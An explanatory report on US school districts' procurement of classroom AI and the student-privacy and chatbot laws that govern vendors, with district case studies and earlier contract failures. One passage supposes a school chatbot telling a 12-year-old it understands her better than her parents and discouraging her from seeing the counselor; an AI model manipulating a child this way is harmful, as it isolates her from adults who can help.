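# School procurement as a way to govern children's exposure to AI

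## How a school district buys software and how AI gets in

School procurement is the process by which a public body that runs schools chooses, contracts for and renews goods and services, including free ones. In the United States that body is usually the school district, which runs a group of local schools and signs their contracts. A district picks the software its students use, sets up their accounts, issues many of the devices they work on, and decides what its vendors (the companies that supply these products and services, paid or free) must promise. Vendors have now built generative AI into many classroom products, so these administrative decisions also determine much of the AI that children encounter at school.

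Most American students work on a device that their district chose. For *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), CoSN, an association of school technologists, surveyed 607 district technology leaders early in the year. About 90% said their district had a device for every middle school student, and 78% said it had one for every student in kindergarten through second grade.

### Who decides

The school board, which is usually elected, approves contracts and sets the district's purchasing rules. The superintendent, the district's chief executive, brings proposals to the board. A technology office checks whether a product is safe to connect and works with the district's existing systems, and a purchasing office handles quotes and bids. Teachers can't normally sign contracts for the district, but they decide what happens in their lessons, and they have often tried a product long before anyone proposes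 buying it.

The technology office has limited say in some districts. About half of the leaders in CoSN's survey sat in the superintendent's cabinet and another third made district-level decisions without a seat there, but 11% only gave advice and 5% said nobody consulted them. One complained of supervisors who bought technology and "did not do any research." District size makes an even bigger difference. Of the districts with fewer than 1,750 students, 78% had between one and three technology staff, while most districts with more than 25,000 students had at least 50. In a district with one technician, that person probably has to review a chatbot's privacy terms as well as handle routine work such as resetting passwords.

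### A purchase, step by step

A software purchase is supposed to start from a need, and Sequeira (2026) describes one that did in *Schools Spend Billions on AI*. Reading scores in the middle schools of Sumner County, Tennessee, had stopped rising, and the district wanted to know whether AI could give students immediate feedback and show teachers where a class was stuck. It tried Coursemojo, an AI tool for reading and writing lessons, in one sixth-grade classroom for five days, then expanded the trial to half of its sixth-grade classrooms and kept the tool afterward.

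Price matters next, because state law usually requires more competition for larger purchases. In Pennsylvania, according to the *January 5 2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a school district can spend up to $13,200 without seeking competing quotations. Between $13,200 and $24,500 it needs three quotations, which it can take by telephone, and above that it must seek formal bids. The state adjusts these thresholds for inflation each year, by at most 3%, according to the Pennsylvania State Association of Boroughs. Formal bidding is slow. For example, *Purchases Subject to Bid/Quotation* (2026), a policy of Pennsylvania's Canton Area School District, requires a weekly advertisement for three weeks in at least two newspapers.

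Other states set different thresholds. The California Department of Education set its bidding threshold at $119,100 for 2026, so a purchase that must be advertised in newspapers in one state may need no formal competition in another. The rules also depend on where the money comes from. Under the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Uniform Grants Guidance*, a district that spent federal grants in 2025 had to collect quotations for purchases of $10,000 or more, even for services, which state rules otherwise exempt. Whether a software subscription counts as a product or a service can therefore make a big difference to how a district must buy it.

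When competition is required, a district can take sealed bids and award the contract to the cheapest responsible bidder, or it can issue a request for proposals describing what it wants and score the responses on more than price. It can also buy through a contract that another organization has already put out to bid. Through the purchasing cooperative PEPPM, for example, a regional education agency in Pennsylvania collects vendors' bids for technology, and school districts across the country can order from the resulting contracts. A small district thus avoids running a competition it would struggle to manage, but it starts from terms it had no part in writing.

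Then staff review the product. In most cases, Sequeira reports, the vendor must sign a data privacy agreement (a contract that limits what it may do with student data), fill in a security questionnaire, and pass legal, privacy and security checks. For AI products, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Rigorous Evaluation of AI Tools* suggests asking at this stage what data the vendor collects, where it stores them, who can see them, when it deletes them, and whether it trains models on them. Staff ask less often whether the product helps students learn. Just over half of the districts in CoSN's survey required vendors to supply information about safety, and 41% required information about the evidence behind a product's design. Nearly a third required no information about safety, evidence, usability, accessibility or compatibility with other systems.

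The board votes on what staff give it, which may be a single paragraph. *Act on agreement with SchoolAI* (2026), an agenda item for a June board meeting, described student use of the chatbot platform SchoolAI as "teacher-driven" and the chatbot activities that teachers set up as "safe." A board member would have to ask how anyone determined that the activities were safe.

The last step is renewal. When a contract expires, the district can demand new terms or stop using the product, and a shorter contract gives it that chance sooner. Many districts seem not to have used these chances. Tracy Weeks of Instructure, which makes the widely used course platform Canvas, told Sequeira that schools had done "a lot of digital hoarding."

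### Four routes for AI

AI reaches students in four ways. A district buys a product for its AI, a vendor adds an AI feature to a product the district already uses, a teacher signs up for a free tool, or a student uses a personal account or phone. The purchasing process was designed for the first of these and fits the other three poorly or not at all.

Haverford Township, a district outside Philadelphia, deliberately bought two AI products in June 2026. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Haverford parents are worried about chatbots in classrooms after a vote* (2026), the board voted 5–3 for one-year contracts with SchoolAI, which offers students AI "tutors," at $12,999, and with Brisk, which drafts quizzes and feedback for teachers, at $22,260. Before buying SchoolAI, the district consulted teachers through an AI working group. SchoolAI's price was $201 below the threshold at which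 Pennsylvania requires quotations, so the district did not legally have to compare it with a rival product. The board debated the contract in public, and one member brought up SchoolAI's chatbots that speak as historical figures. Its Anne Frank chatbot had left out critical facts about the Nazis' role in the Holocaust. The technology director answered that the district could choose not to use that feature. The contract comes up for renewal in 2027.

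Haverford mostly skipped the statement of need. Dave Schwartz, a board member who supports teaching children about AI, said "I can't vote for something that I don't understand," because nobody had told the board how classes would use the product. Administrators wanted to buy it because teachers were already using free AI tools, and the district wanted to move them onto products it had chosen. That is a sensible reason for the district to have a contract, but it doesn't explain what students should do with a chatbot.

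Outside money can change the order of the steps. In Allentown, another Pennsylvania district, the nonprofit Digital Promise paid $45,754 for a pilot of Coursemojo. That sum would have been well above the state's threshold for formal bids if the district had been buying goods with its own money. By the time board members saw the product demonstrated at a meeting, 1,048 students and 17 teachers were using it, the local outlet LehighValleyNews.com reported in *Allentown School District pilots AI teacher assistant*. Such a pilot may be the best way to learn whether a tool works, but if the board later considers paying for it, saying no will mean taking it away from about a thousand children.

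An AI feature added to a product the district already uses goes through far fewer purchasing steps than a new product. For example, Chicago Public Schools' *AI Tools*, a page for district staff, lists Google's Gemini as the approved chatbot and explains that users can open it on its own or from an icon in the toolbars of the Google suite they already have. Nobody in the district has to state a need for a feature that arrives this way. If the feature has no separate price, the district has no amount to compare with its purchasing thresholds, so it doesn't collect quotations or issue a request for proposals. The board approved the suite, perhaps years earlier, and has no obvious occasion to vote again before renewal.

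The privacy review is the one step a district can still insist on. Chicago requires vendors to agree not to store data from the district's use or train models on it. But a district has to notice a new feature before it can review it. In a 2024 checklist, CITE, an association of school technology staff in California, asked whether anyone had confirmed with the vendor that the existing privacy agreement covers the new AI features. An agreement signed for a word processor may not describe any of the data that students type into a chatbot. These features also come in products that schools rely on heavily. Adobe, Grammarly and the children's programming site Scratch entered Instructure's 2024 list of the forty most-used school products, and Instructure said this showed how fast AI was spreading in schools, according to The Learning Counsel.

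Even a product bought for its AI can change substantially between board votes. Government Technology's *Allentown Schools Dive Into AI With Chatbot, Summer Institute* (2026) describes how Coursemojo worked that February. AI sorted each student's answer by how well it met criteria educators had written, and the student then received feedback from a bank of human-written responses. A reviewer would be right to treat this design as much more confined than an open chatbot. During the same school year, the company reformatted the feedback, added grammar lessons and introduced a function that suggests which students need to talk with the teacher. One teacher said his version looked completely different from September's. By his account, the changes were improvements, and they came from complaints by students and teachers, but a review in September would not have covered them.

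Free tools can bypass the whole purchasing process because their price falls below every purchasing threshold in the country. Haverford's teachers were using Brisk well before the board paid for it, and the superintendent said that 97 of them were on the free version. A teacher who signs up accepts click-through terms, the vendor's standard conditions shown on a screen, and cannot negotiate them. Unless the district has a separate rule for free products, no one reviews the privacy terms, the board does not vote, and there is no renewal date. Although Brisk is a tool for teachers, it can still take in students' work, since a teacher who wants feedback on an essay has to give the software the essay. One Haverford parent said that her child's teacher had directed students to upload their essays to an AI tool themselves.

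Most districts have rules for free products. In CoSN's survey, 65% required a review by the technology office, 61% kept a list of approved apps, and 14% had no process. These figures don't measure how often teachers follow the rules, and the technology leaders who answered the survey are not the best placed to know.

Procurement doesn't cover a student's own account or phone, because the district neither buys it nor signs a contract for it. The same Haverford parent said that her older child had watched classmates run math questions through AI on their phones. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, found that 86% of students had used AI in the 2024–25 school year and a quarter used it every day, according to CBS News' *AI use in schools and classrooms is booming*. Those figures cover far more than the products districts had approved. A district can ban phones during the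 school day, as 58% of the districts in CoSN's survey do, but that rule governs students' conduct and places no obligations on a vendor.

### How three districts vet AI

Districts have been faster to write rules on AI than to change how they buy software. In CoSN's survey, 79% of districts had some guidelines on generative AI in 2026, up from 57% a year earlier, but only 19% had revised their policies on adopting instructional materials and technology to account for it.

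Allentown's school district reviews AI products in two phases and sets some nonnegotiable conditions. Superintendent Carol Birks told Sequeira that these include student safety and data security. Vendors must agree that the district exclusively owns chat logs and everything else users generate, and must state explicitly that they will not sell student data or use it to train AI models. Birks also said she would welcome state help, since each district bears the whole burden of these decisions.

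New York City, the largest school system in the country, relies more on disclosure. Vendors must tell the district what their AI tools can do, in terms that schools can explain to families, and may not train models on student data. The checks take place in a review called ERMA (Enterprise Request Management Application), which has ten steps, according to News 12 New York. State law backs part of this review. According to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, each vendor must sign an agreement on student information, explain what it collects and how it protects it, and meet recognized security standards.

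ERMA covers only privacy and security. In March 2026 Chalkbeat reported that the city expected to add guidelines on algorithmic bias and teaching effectiveness by June, but the city's page for the 2026–27 school year still lists both as outside ERMA. Approval therefore means that a product handles data acceptably, and the city has had to decide separately whether children should use it. For 2026–27 it barred generative AI that students use themselves ("student-facing AI") up to eighth grade and approved five pilots for high schools. In one of them, students use Brisk for 20 to 40 minutes a week. Haverford's 97 teachers had found the same company's free product on their own.

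Parents in New York also have a hard time finding out which tools have passed. Staff can log in to a district portal to check a tool's status. The NYC Department of Education publishes vendors' answers to privacy questions, as state law requires, but warns that this is not a list of approved vendors and that some of the agreements have expired. The Parent Coalition for Student Privacy's *Problems with the NYC Dept. of Education’s AI Guidance* reports that officials refused to name the approved AI products in use, citing non-disclosure agreements with the vendors. The coalition campaigns against the city's AI plans, so this is one side's account. If it is accurate, the city agreed to terms that reduce the openness its own review is meant to provide.

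Chicago's approach is the strictest about access. Since December 2025 it has blocked unapproved third-party generative AI on its network. To get approved, a vendor must show that it meets the district's standards by responding to an annual request for qualifications. Chicago Public Schools' *AI Guidance for Vendors* requires documents on data practices, information on age restrictions, and a commitment not to train models on district material without permission. A vendor whose product runs on another company's AI model also needs permission to share district material with that company. A committee reviews each school-based pilot at three points.

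Chicago warns staff that approval can take up to a year and a half. A vendor may replace its underlying model more than once in that time, so the district risks approving a product that has changed since it was examined. Still, blocking makes a contract a condition of getting onto the network, which the other two reviews can't do alone.

### The size of the task

The number of products to vet is enormous. Instructure's latest report, which Sequeira cites, counted an average of 3,001 digital tools per district and found that students and teachers used four of them on average. Its previous count, for 2024–25, was 2,982, nearly 9% more than the year before (eSchool News, 2025). The small rise since then may mean nothing, because the two counts use different data. The newer one uses records of launches from Canvas by more than 12.6 million people. The older one came from LearnPlatform, Instructure's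 tracking product, and *The EdTech Top 40*, also from Instructure, describes the data as covering 3.7 million students and more than 10,200 products between September 2024 and May 2025. The long-term growth is clear. Klein (2022), in *The Number of Ed-Tech Tools School Districts Use Has Almost Tripled*, gave monthly averages of 548 tools per district in 2017–18 and 1,417 in 2021–22.

The figure may be too high, since Instructure sells software for managing these tools and counts even a website that one teacher opened once. But if it is roughly right, one reviewer would need 75 working weeks to spend an hour on each product, and an hour is barely enough to read the privacy policy. A very small district presumably uses fewer tools than average, but it has only one to three people to review them alongside their other work. Even Chicago, one of the country's largest districts, has only hundreds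 of products in its catalog of reviewed software.

### Is procurement a good place to govern AI?

The argument for using procurement to govern AI is that a contract binds the vendor, whereas a district's guidelines bind only its own staff and students. If a vendor agrees not to train its models on children's essays and then does so, the district can enforce the contract. Districts also don't have to wait for a legislature, since they sign contracts with vendors every week and can start asking for better terms at the next renewal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* calls procurement "a high-leverage intervention point" for these reasons. It adds that conditions of purchase offer an option between a ban and no rules at all, and that they can prevent harm before a child uses the product.

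The same memo also contains much of the case against relying on procurement. Districts buy AI through processes designed for conventional software, which does the same thing each time, and those processes rarely require a review of training data or of how accuracy varies between groups of students. Thousands of districts negotiate separately with vendors who negotiate contracts for a living, and some districts simply accept the standard terms, which can restrict their right to audit the product. The Federation wants states to set common requirements and supply the expertise. Its memo therefore supports procurement backed by a state, but is rather discouraging about what a small district can do alone.

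Mark Schneider of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, described the underlying problem to Sequeira as an "asymmetry between what the providers know and what the districts know." A vendor knows how its product fails and what it plans to change next month, while the district has only a demonstration and a completed questionnaire to go on. Even Los Angeles, which had far more staff than most districts, paid $3 million for a chatbot from AllHere, a company that later went bankrupt and whose founder prosecutors charged with fraud. Some problems appear only when a product is in use, and the school may be the first to see them. Janice Mak of Arizona State University told Sequeira about a middle school teacher who, while piloting an AI tool, found that it unfairly penalized or misread students who were still learning English. The students themselves noticed the problem,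 which a security questionnaire would not have caught.

Vendors have long known more about their products than public buyers do, but a district or state with money can narrow that gap by hiring experts, testing products and sharing the results. Free products are harder to govern because a district's leverage comes from being able to refuse to sign a contract, and people can start using a free product without asking the district to sign one. In March 2026 Chalkbeat reported that New York's review applied to contracts for AI tools and that free tools did not have to go through it. The city later published a page requiring approval for every tool before a child uses it, though it is unclear who would notice a violation. Haverford obtained a contract by paying for a product its teachers already had. Chicago blocks products it hasn't approved, but only on the district's network, so the block doesn't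 affect a phone using a data plan. A signed contract may also cover only some of a person's accounts. Chicago tells staff to sign in to Microsoft's Copilot through the district's Microsoft system because the privacy agreement doesn't cover personal accounts, even those opened with a school email address.

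## What student privacy law requires of districts and vendors

Districts ask vendors to sign privacy agreements largely because of the federal Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA). It stops a school from giving a student's records to outsiders, including the company that runs a classroom app, without a parent's permission. An exception lets the district share records without permission if it controls what the company does with them, and districts normally establish that control by contract. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) and many state laws add duties, some of which bind vendors that have signed no agreement with the district.

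### FERPA and the "school official" exception

FERPA applies to schools and agencies that receive money from US Department of Education programs, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. In practice, that includes every public school district. The law places duties on the district and affects vendors only through what the district requires of them.

A school must generally get a parent's signed and dated written consent before disclosing identifiable information from a student's education records, according to EdLaw's *Disclosure conditions, the school-official exception, and redisclosure*, which reproduces the regulations as they stood in September 2026. The right to consent passes to the student at 18. A district with thousands of digital tools could not collect a signed form for every child and every product.

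Districts therefore rely on an exception for "school officials" who have a legitimate educational interest in the records. The phrase suggests teachers and principals, but the Education Department extended it to outside contractors in a 2008 rule, the Federal Register's *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2008). The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) sets three conditions for a contractor:

- It performs a service for which the school would otherwise use its own employees.
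- It is under the school's direct control in how it uses and maintains education records.
- It obeys FERPA's limits on reuse, so it may use the records only for the purpose for which the school shared them and may not pass them on without permission.

An AI tutor easily meets the employee condition, since districts employ people to tutor and to comment on essays. Direct control is harder to establish because district staff can't watch what happens on a vendor's servers and must rely on written terms. The regulation doesn't require a written contract for this exception, but it is difficult to see how a district could show direct control without one. Click-through terms are weak evidence of control, particularly if they let the vendor change its data practices at will.

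The limits on reusing student data matter for AI because many school chatbots run on another company's model, and the vendor may send students' questions to that company to generate answers. The district therefore needs to know who supplies the model and make sure the same limits apply to that supplier. This is one reason privacy agreements usually have a clause on subcontractors.

Some critics regard the exception as a loophole. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank with corporate supporters, defends it in *Who Exactly IS a "School Official" Anyway?* by comparing a school's vendor to the firm that runs a bank's website. The customer deals with the bank, and the firm acts as the bank's agent. The comparison is reasonable, but a district may have only one technician rather than a compliance department like a bank's. The think tank concedes that it is fair to ask whether schools restrict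 their vendors properly.

If a district or vendor violates FERPA, the law provides few practical remedies. The Education Department can withdraw federal money from a district, but that is far out of proportion to one badly drafted chatbot contract. If a vendor improperly passes on student records, the department can also bar it from receiving more from that district for at least five years. Parents can complain to the department but can't sue, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that FERPA doesn't give individuals rights they can enforce in court.

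### COPPA and consent given by schools

COPPA imposes duties on a company that runs an online service if the service is directed to children under 13 or the company knows it is collecting personal information from them. The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) requires the company to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting this information. Parents may review what the company has collected, have it deleted and forbid further collection. The company also may not make a child provide more information than an activity reasonably needs.

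Under COPPA, a general-purpose chatbot isn't "directed to children" merely because its content is suitable for them, but a vendor that sets up accounts for a sixth-grade class will have trouble claiming not to know the users' ages. Most high school students are too old to be covered. The law also generally doesn't apply to nonprofits, some of which make popular classroom software.

For many years, guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, has allowed a school to consent in place of parents. The school can authorize a company to collect children's information for an educational service that the school wants, but the company has to ask the parents if it wants the data for unrelated commercial purposes.

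In January 2024 the FTC proposed writing this arrangement into the COPPA rule. The draft would have required a written agreement between the school and the operator, and would have put the operator under the school's direct control. These requirements would have brought COPPA close to FERPA. The final rule of April 2025 omitted them. The FTC explained that the Education Department planned to amend its FERPA regulations and that the two sets of rules might conflict. It said it would continue to enforce COPPA in schools under its existing guidance.

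PIPC, a children's privacy group, called this reason "a flimsy excuse" in *Webinar on New COPPA Rule and PIPC's Initial Thoughts* and argued that schools and parents would remain uncertain about their position. It also thought moving consent back to parents would be a mistake, because parents would have to assess complicated data risks themselves and teachers might give up on useful software. The uncertainty about schools was not new. *A view from DC*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, described COPPA's application to school software as "generally agreed to be ambiguous." In 2026, a vendor that relies on a school's consent still depends on guidance, which the FTC can change more easily than a rule.

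The FTC's 2025 COPPA rule changed what companies must do once COPPA applies. It took effect on June 23, 2025, and companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of it. It adds biometric identifiers, such as voiceprints, to the definition of personal information, and it tightens the requirements on security, retention and deletion. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Finalizes COPPA Rule* notes that parents must also be able to consent separately to the disclosure of a child's data to third parties. A company doesn't need that separate consent for disclosures integral to the service, but the FTC said in its explanation of the rule that training AI is not integral.

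A company needs new parental consent for a "material" change in its privacy practices, but simply adding a third-party recipient doesn't count as one, according to The Toy Association's *Updated COPPA Rule Requirements Take Effect April 22* (2026). A vendor whose product is built on another company's AI model might therefore be able to add a second AI supplier without going back to the parents, or to the school that consented for them. A district that wants to hear about such changes should probably require notice in the contract.

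### State laws that bind vendors, districts or both

In 2014, California passed one law regulating vendors and another regulating their contracts. The vendor law, the Student Online Personal Information Protection Act (SOPIPA), applies directly to companies that provide online services for schools. It prohibits them from targeting advertising with student data, building profiles of students for non-school purposes and selling student information, and it requires reasonable security. The law became operative on January 1, 2016, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1177*. A vendor has to obey it even if a teacher signed up for the product without telling anybody. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (2025) wrote in a letter supporting a revision of the law that more than twenty states have followed California's lead.

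The other statute, Education Code section 49073.1, sets out what a district's contract must include when a vendor stores student records or supplies software that collects them. It covers contracts signed, amended or renewed since January 1, 2015, according to Student Privacy Compass' *California AB 1584 Compliance Checklist for School District Technology Services Agreements*. Each contract must state that student records remain the district's property and under its control. It must also limit how the vendor uses the records and address security, breaches, deletion and parents' access. EdLaw's *Cal. Ed. Code §49073.1* calls the statute "the mirror image of SOPIPA." A contract that lacks the required terms can become void if nobody fixes it after notice. This is quite useful to a small district, whose negotiator can point out that the law requires these terms.

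California's *Student Online Personal Information Protection Act* (SOPIPA, 2014) had a serious gap in its definition of a vendor. It covered only services that were used "primarily" for school purposes and were both designed and marketed for schools. A company could sell a general product to districts and argue that it had never designed it for them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed *AB 1159* (text on GovBuddy) on September 10, 2026 to close this gap. SOPIPA will now cover a company if it knows that schools use its product and it either designed or marketed the product for them. The changes for schools take effect in January 2027, and a new chapter protecting college students takes effect that July.

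The bill also changes enforcement. Only the state attorney general could enforce SOPIPA, and there was a single enforcement action in nearly a decade, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *AB 1159*. The group sponsored the bill, so it had reason to stress the failure, but one case is very few for an industry this size. Under the new version, a student who has suffered actual damages can sue for those damages or $500 per violation, whichever is greater. The student must first send the company written notice and wait 60 days, and an individual suit can't continue if the company fixes the problem, according to CalMatters' *AB 1159*. A family may find it hard to prove actual damages when an essay ends up in a training set.

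New York's Education Law 2-d, also from 2014, combines the two Californian methods. It puts duties on districts and on the companies that receive student data from them, and it prohibits selling that data or using it for marketing. Every contract must include a data security and privacy plan. The district must also publish a parents' bill of rights with information about each contract, including why the vendor gets the data and what happens to it when the contract ends. New York City posts vendors' answers online because of this requirement.

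New York's regulations also count click-through terms as a contract, so a free app needs the same protections as a paid one. A teacher who clicks "I agree" on a chatbot's standard terms may therefore put the district in breach of state law before any student uses the chatbot.

Illinois went further on openness. Its Student Online Personal Protection Act (SOPPA) was originally much like SOPIPA, but amendments that took effect in July 2021 require a written agreement before a vendor receives student data from a school. Each district must decide which employees may sign these agreements, post a list of the vendors it has agreements with, and explain what data they hold. Illinois parents should be able to look up which companies have their child's information, which is much harder for parents in New York City.

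### One conversation under each law

Suppose a 12-year-old uses her district account to sign in to a chatbot that her English teacher assigned. She pastes in an essay about her family and asks how to improve the ending. She adds that her parents are separating and she can't sleep. The vendor, a for-profit company, stores the conversation under her name.

| Law | Does it cover her message? | May the vendor train a model on it? | Who can have it deleted? |
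|---|---|---|---|
| FERPA | Probably | Not for its own separate purposes | The district |
| COPPA | Yes, because she is under 13 | Not for unrelated commercial purposes, unless a parent agrees | A parent, or the school if it gave the consent |
| California, from January 2027 | Yes | No, but with a disputed exception | The district, and a parent only after she leaves it |
| New York | Probably | No | The district, through its contract |
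| Illinois | Yes | SOPPA has no specific ban | The district |

FERPA probably covers a student's message to a chatbot, but only if the message counts as an education record. An education record must relate directly to a student, and the school or someone acting for it must maintain the record. The message clearly relates to the student, but it is less certain that anyone "maintains" it. In *Owasso v. Falvo* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a paper graded by a classmate was not yet an education record because the school wasn't keeping it. On similar reasoning, FERPA might not cover a chat that disappears when the student closes the window. A stored log that her teacher can read looks much more like a record, so the vendor's retention settings may affect whether FERPA applies. New York's law raises the same question because it protects information that comes from student records.

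California law mostly avoids the question of what "maintain" means. SOPIPA covers whatever a student creates or provides while using a product for school, including documents, text messages and searches. The state's contract statute defines student records to include information that a vendor acquires directly from a student through software a district employee assigned. Law Insider's *Common use of STUDENT DATA PRIVACY Clause in Contracts* shows districts copying that definition into their agreements. Districts elsewhere could do the same. Allentown's condition that the district owns all chat logs largely serves the same purpose.

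Whether vendors may train AI models on student data is the most contested point. FERPA lets a vendor use a student's message only for the purpose for which the school shared it. Training a general model to sell to other customers clearly falls outside that purpose, but a vendor could argue that improving the tutor the student is using is part of the service. COPPA leaves some room for the same argument when the school has given consent. New York is stricter than either, because its regulations treat the use of student data to develop or improve products for students as a commercial purpose, which state law forbids.

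Under California's new ban, a vendor may not use identifiable student information to train generative AI or develop any other AI system. The older versions of the bill that CalMatters reproduces had an exception for training that served a school purpose and benefited the school. Lawmakers removed it, which suggests they meant the ban to be complete. But the final text keeps an older provision, under which none of SOPIPA's prohibitions stops a vendor from using information to maintain, develop or improve its own product. A company that tunes its tutoring model on student essays will surely argue that it is improving its product. A court may well reject that argument, given the deleted exception, but a district can avoid waiting for a ruling by writing into its contract a ban with no exception for product improvement.

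These rules don't prevent vendors from training AI on student data once they have removed everything that identifies a student. California will require vendors to let the district review their method for doing this before they use the data. The district doesn't have to review it, but if it does, the vendor needs its approval. Few districts have anyone who could judge whether the method works. An essay about a family separation, for example, is hard to anonymize because the story may identify the writer even without a name.

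Parents have limited power to delete a child's school records. FERPA lets them inspect the records and ask for corrections, but gives them no general right to have anything erased. COPPA does give parents a right to deletion, but under the FTC's guidance the school exercises it when the school gave the consent. In California, the district can demand deletion at any time, but a parent can demand it directly only after proving that the child has been out of the district for at least 60 days. Even then, the right doesn't cover permanent records or official files such as records of academic work. While the child is enrolled, parents need to persuade the district to act.

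Deletion is also limited because erasing a stored conversation doesn't remove what a model has learned from it. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Governor signs PRC-Sponsored AB 1159 into law* (2026) notes that once a company has trained a model on a student's information, "there is no getting it back." A ban on training therefore has to apply before the student starts typing.

### Rules about data and rules about answers

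Suppose the chatbot tells the student that it understands her better than her parents do, that she can always talk to it instead, and that there's no need to bother the school counselor. The vendor would still have complied with every law in the table, because it has not sold her data, shown her an advertisement or trained a model on her essay.

Legislators wrote these laws for software that stored information about children, and they were concerned about leaks, sales and advertising. These harms are real, and a single breach of the Canvas platform in 2026 exposed hundreds of millions of records, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse. But a reviewer who checks only for those harms could approve a chatbot without reading any of its answers. The federal internet filtering law doesn't solve this problem either, since it mainly concerns obscene and harmful images.

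Privacy rules can indirectly affect what a chatbot will discuss with a student, sometimes for the worse. California's revised SOPIPA bars vendors from knowingly collecting information about a student's sexual orientation, immigration status or reproductive health. That protects students from having such facts leaked or subpoenaed. But a boy who asks a chatbot how to tell his parents he is gay has given the vendor this information, and the text doesn't specify how the chatbot should handle it. A cautious vendor might block the subject altogether, even though the law is meant to protect students like him.

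California also passed a law that regulates chatbots' answers, "Adam's Law", which Newsom signed on the same day as the SOPIPA changes. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025, and OpenAI, whose chatbot he had used, supported it (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026). Another measure in the package lets families opt out of school laptops (Education Week, *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media*, 2026).

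*SB 1119*, in GovBuddy's text, regulates anyone who makes a "companion chatbot" available to users in the state. From July 2027, an operator that lets children use its chatbot must take reasonable measures to prevent it from encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest or claiming to be conscious. The chatbot also may not claim a special understanding of the child, encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support or discourage the child from taking a health or safety concern to an appropriate adult. The imaginary reply above breaks several of these rules. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one.

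It is unclear whether the law covers school chatbots. The statutory text, as reproduced by the law firm Sidley, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is capable of meeting a user's social needs. Another firm, ZwillGen, thinks this presumably includes most general-purpose chatbots, because a system only has to be capable of meeting those needs, not designed to. On that interpretation, an open-ended school chatbot is probably covered, but a narrow reading tutor might not be, since the definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as "productivity and analysis related to source information."

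The law exempts colleges that provide a chatbot exclusively for educational settings, but it has no matching exemption for schools. A district that gives its students a companion chatbot might count as an operator, though lawmakers seem to have been thinking of companies. The default settings would also be awkward in a classroom, because they limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day and turn off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change them, through an account linked to the child's. If the child has only a district account with no parent attached, the teacher can't change the settings either, so they have to stay as they are.

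The law also requires a risk assessment before an operator releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. A district could ask to see the assessment before buying. Independent audits are required from 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Most companies that specialize in school software probably fall below that threshold, while Google and Microsoft would have to comply from the start.

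Other states may draw the boundary elsewhere. The Future of Privacy Forum's chart *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (March 2026) grouped bills then pending by how they defined a chatbot. One group, with bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, applied to chatbots open to the general public and excluded embedded features and tools confined to a narrow topic. Such a law could exclude an AI tutor inside a district's existing reading program on both grounds. Bills in Utah and Nebraska used size as one criterion, covering chatbots with at least a million monthly users, a threshold that a new classroom product may not reach.

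Even where Adam's Law applies, its rules on chatbot answers concern safety and emotional manipulation, and don't require a chatbot to teach well or get its facts right. SchoolAI's Anne Frank chatbot could have complied with all of them despite its omissions.

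## What earlier school technology contracts achieved

American school districts signed contracts for email, tablets and student databases long before they bought chatbots. Some of those deals failed so publicly that outsiders could learn what the vendor had promised, what it did instead and who stopped it. These cases are the best available evidence on whether a district can make an AI vendor keep its promises. They are mostly discouraging, because lawsuits, news reports and bankruptcies ended more bad arrangements than contract terms did.

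### Google and student email

By April 2014 more than 30 million students, teachers and administrators were using Google Apps for Education, a free package that included Gmail. Google left advertising off by default, though a school's administrator could turn it on. Google's software went through the mail even when ads were off. According to Education Week's *Google Amends Terms for Scanning User Data* (2014), a spokeswoman confirmed that the company did "scan and index" students' messages, though she said it did not target ads at students. She also confirmed that Google's general terms of service and privacy policy applied to students. The company had previously said publicly that they did not, so a district that relied on those statements had misunderstood its own agreement.

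On April 30, 2014, Google announced that it had permanently removed ad scanning from school accounts (Bout, 2014, *Protecting Students with Google Apps*). It also removed administrators' option to turn on ads. EdWeek Market Brief's *Google Abandons Scanning of Student Email Accounts* (2014) attributed the decision to a lawsuit and to Education Week's report on the practice six weeks earlier. The plaintiffs claimed that Google's data mining broke federal and state wiretap and privacy laws, and the case was due for trial that October. One of their lawyers said they had obtained "a substantial portion of the relief" they wanted, according to Education Week's *Google Ends Scanning of Student Emails for Ad Purposes* (2014).

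Districts' contracts seem to have had almost nothing to do with Google's promise not to use student data for advertising. Schools paid nothing for the service, so they had no payment to withhold, and the plaintiffs relied on wiretap law. But the promise covered every school account at once, including those of districts unaware of the problem. No single district could have negotiated that, although Danish and Dutch public bodies later bargained with Google jointly. The promise was also narrow, since a company could keep it while using the same data to develop other products.

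### inBloom

inBloom was a nonprofit that planned to store student records from several states in one place, where classroom software could draw on them. The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation gave it $100 million, according to Herold (2017), and it launched in 2013. Under its model, states and districts were supposed to keep control of their own records and decide which companies could use them.

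Parents and advocacy groups didn't trust this arrangement, and the participating states dropped out one by one, as Data & Society's *The Legacy of inBloom* (2017) recounts. New York's lawmakers used the state budget to order the state to end its relationship with inBloom. On April 21, 2014, inBloom announced that it would close, WNYC's *Sun Sets on Controversial Student Data Project inBloom* (2014) reported. inBloom's chief executive called the closure "a real missed opportunity for teachers."

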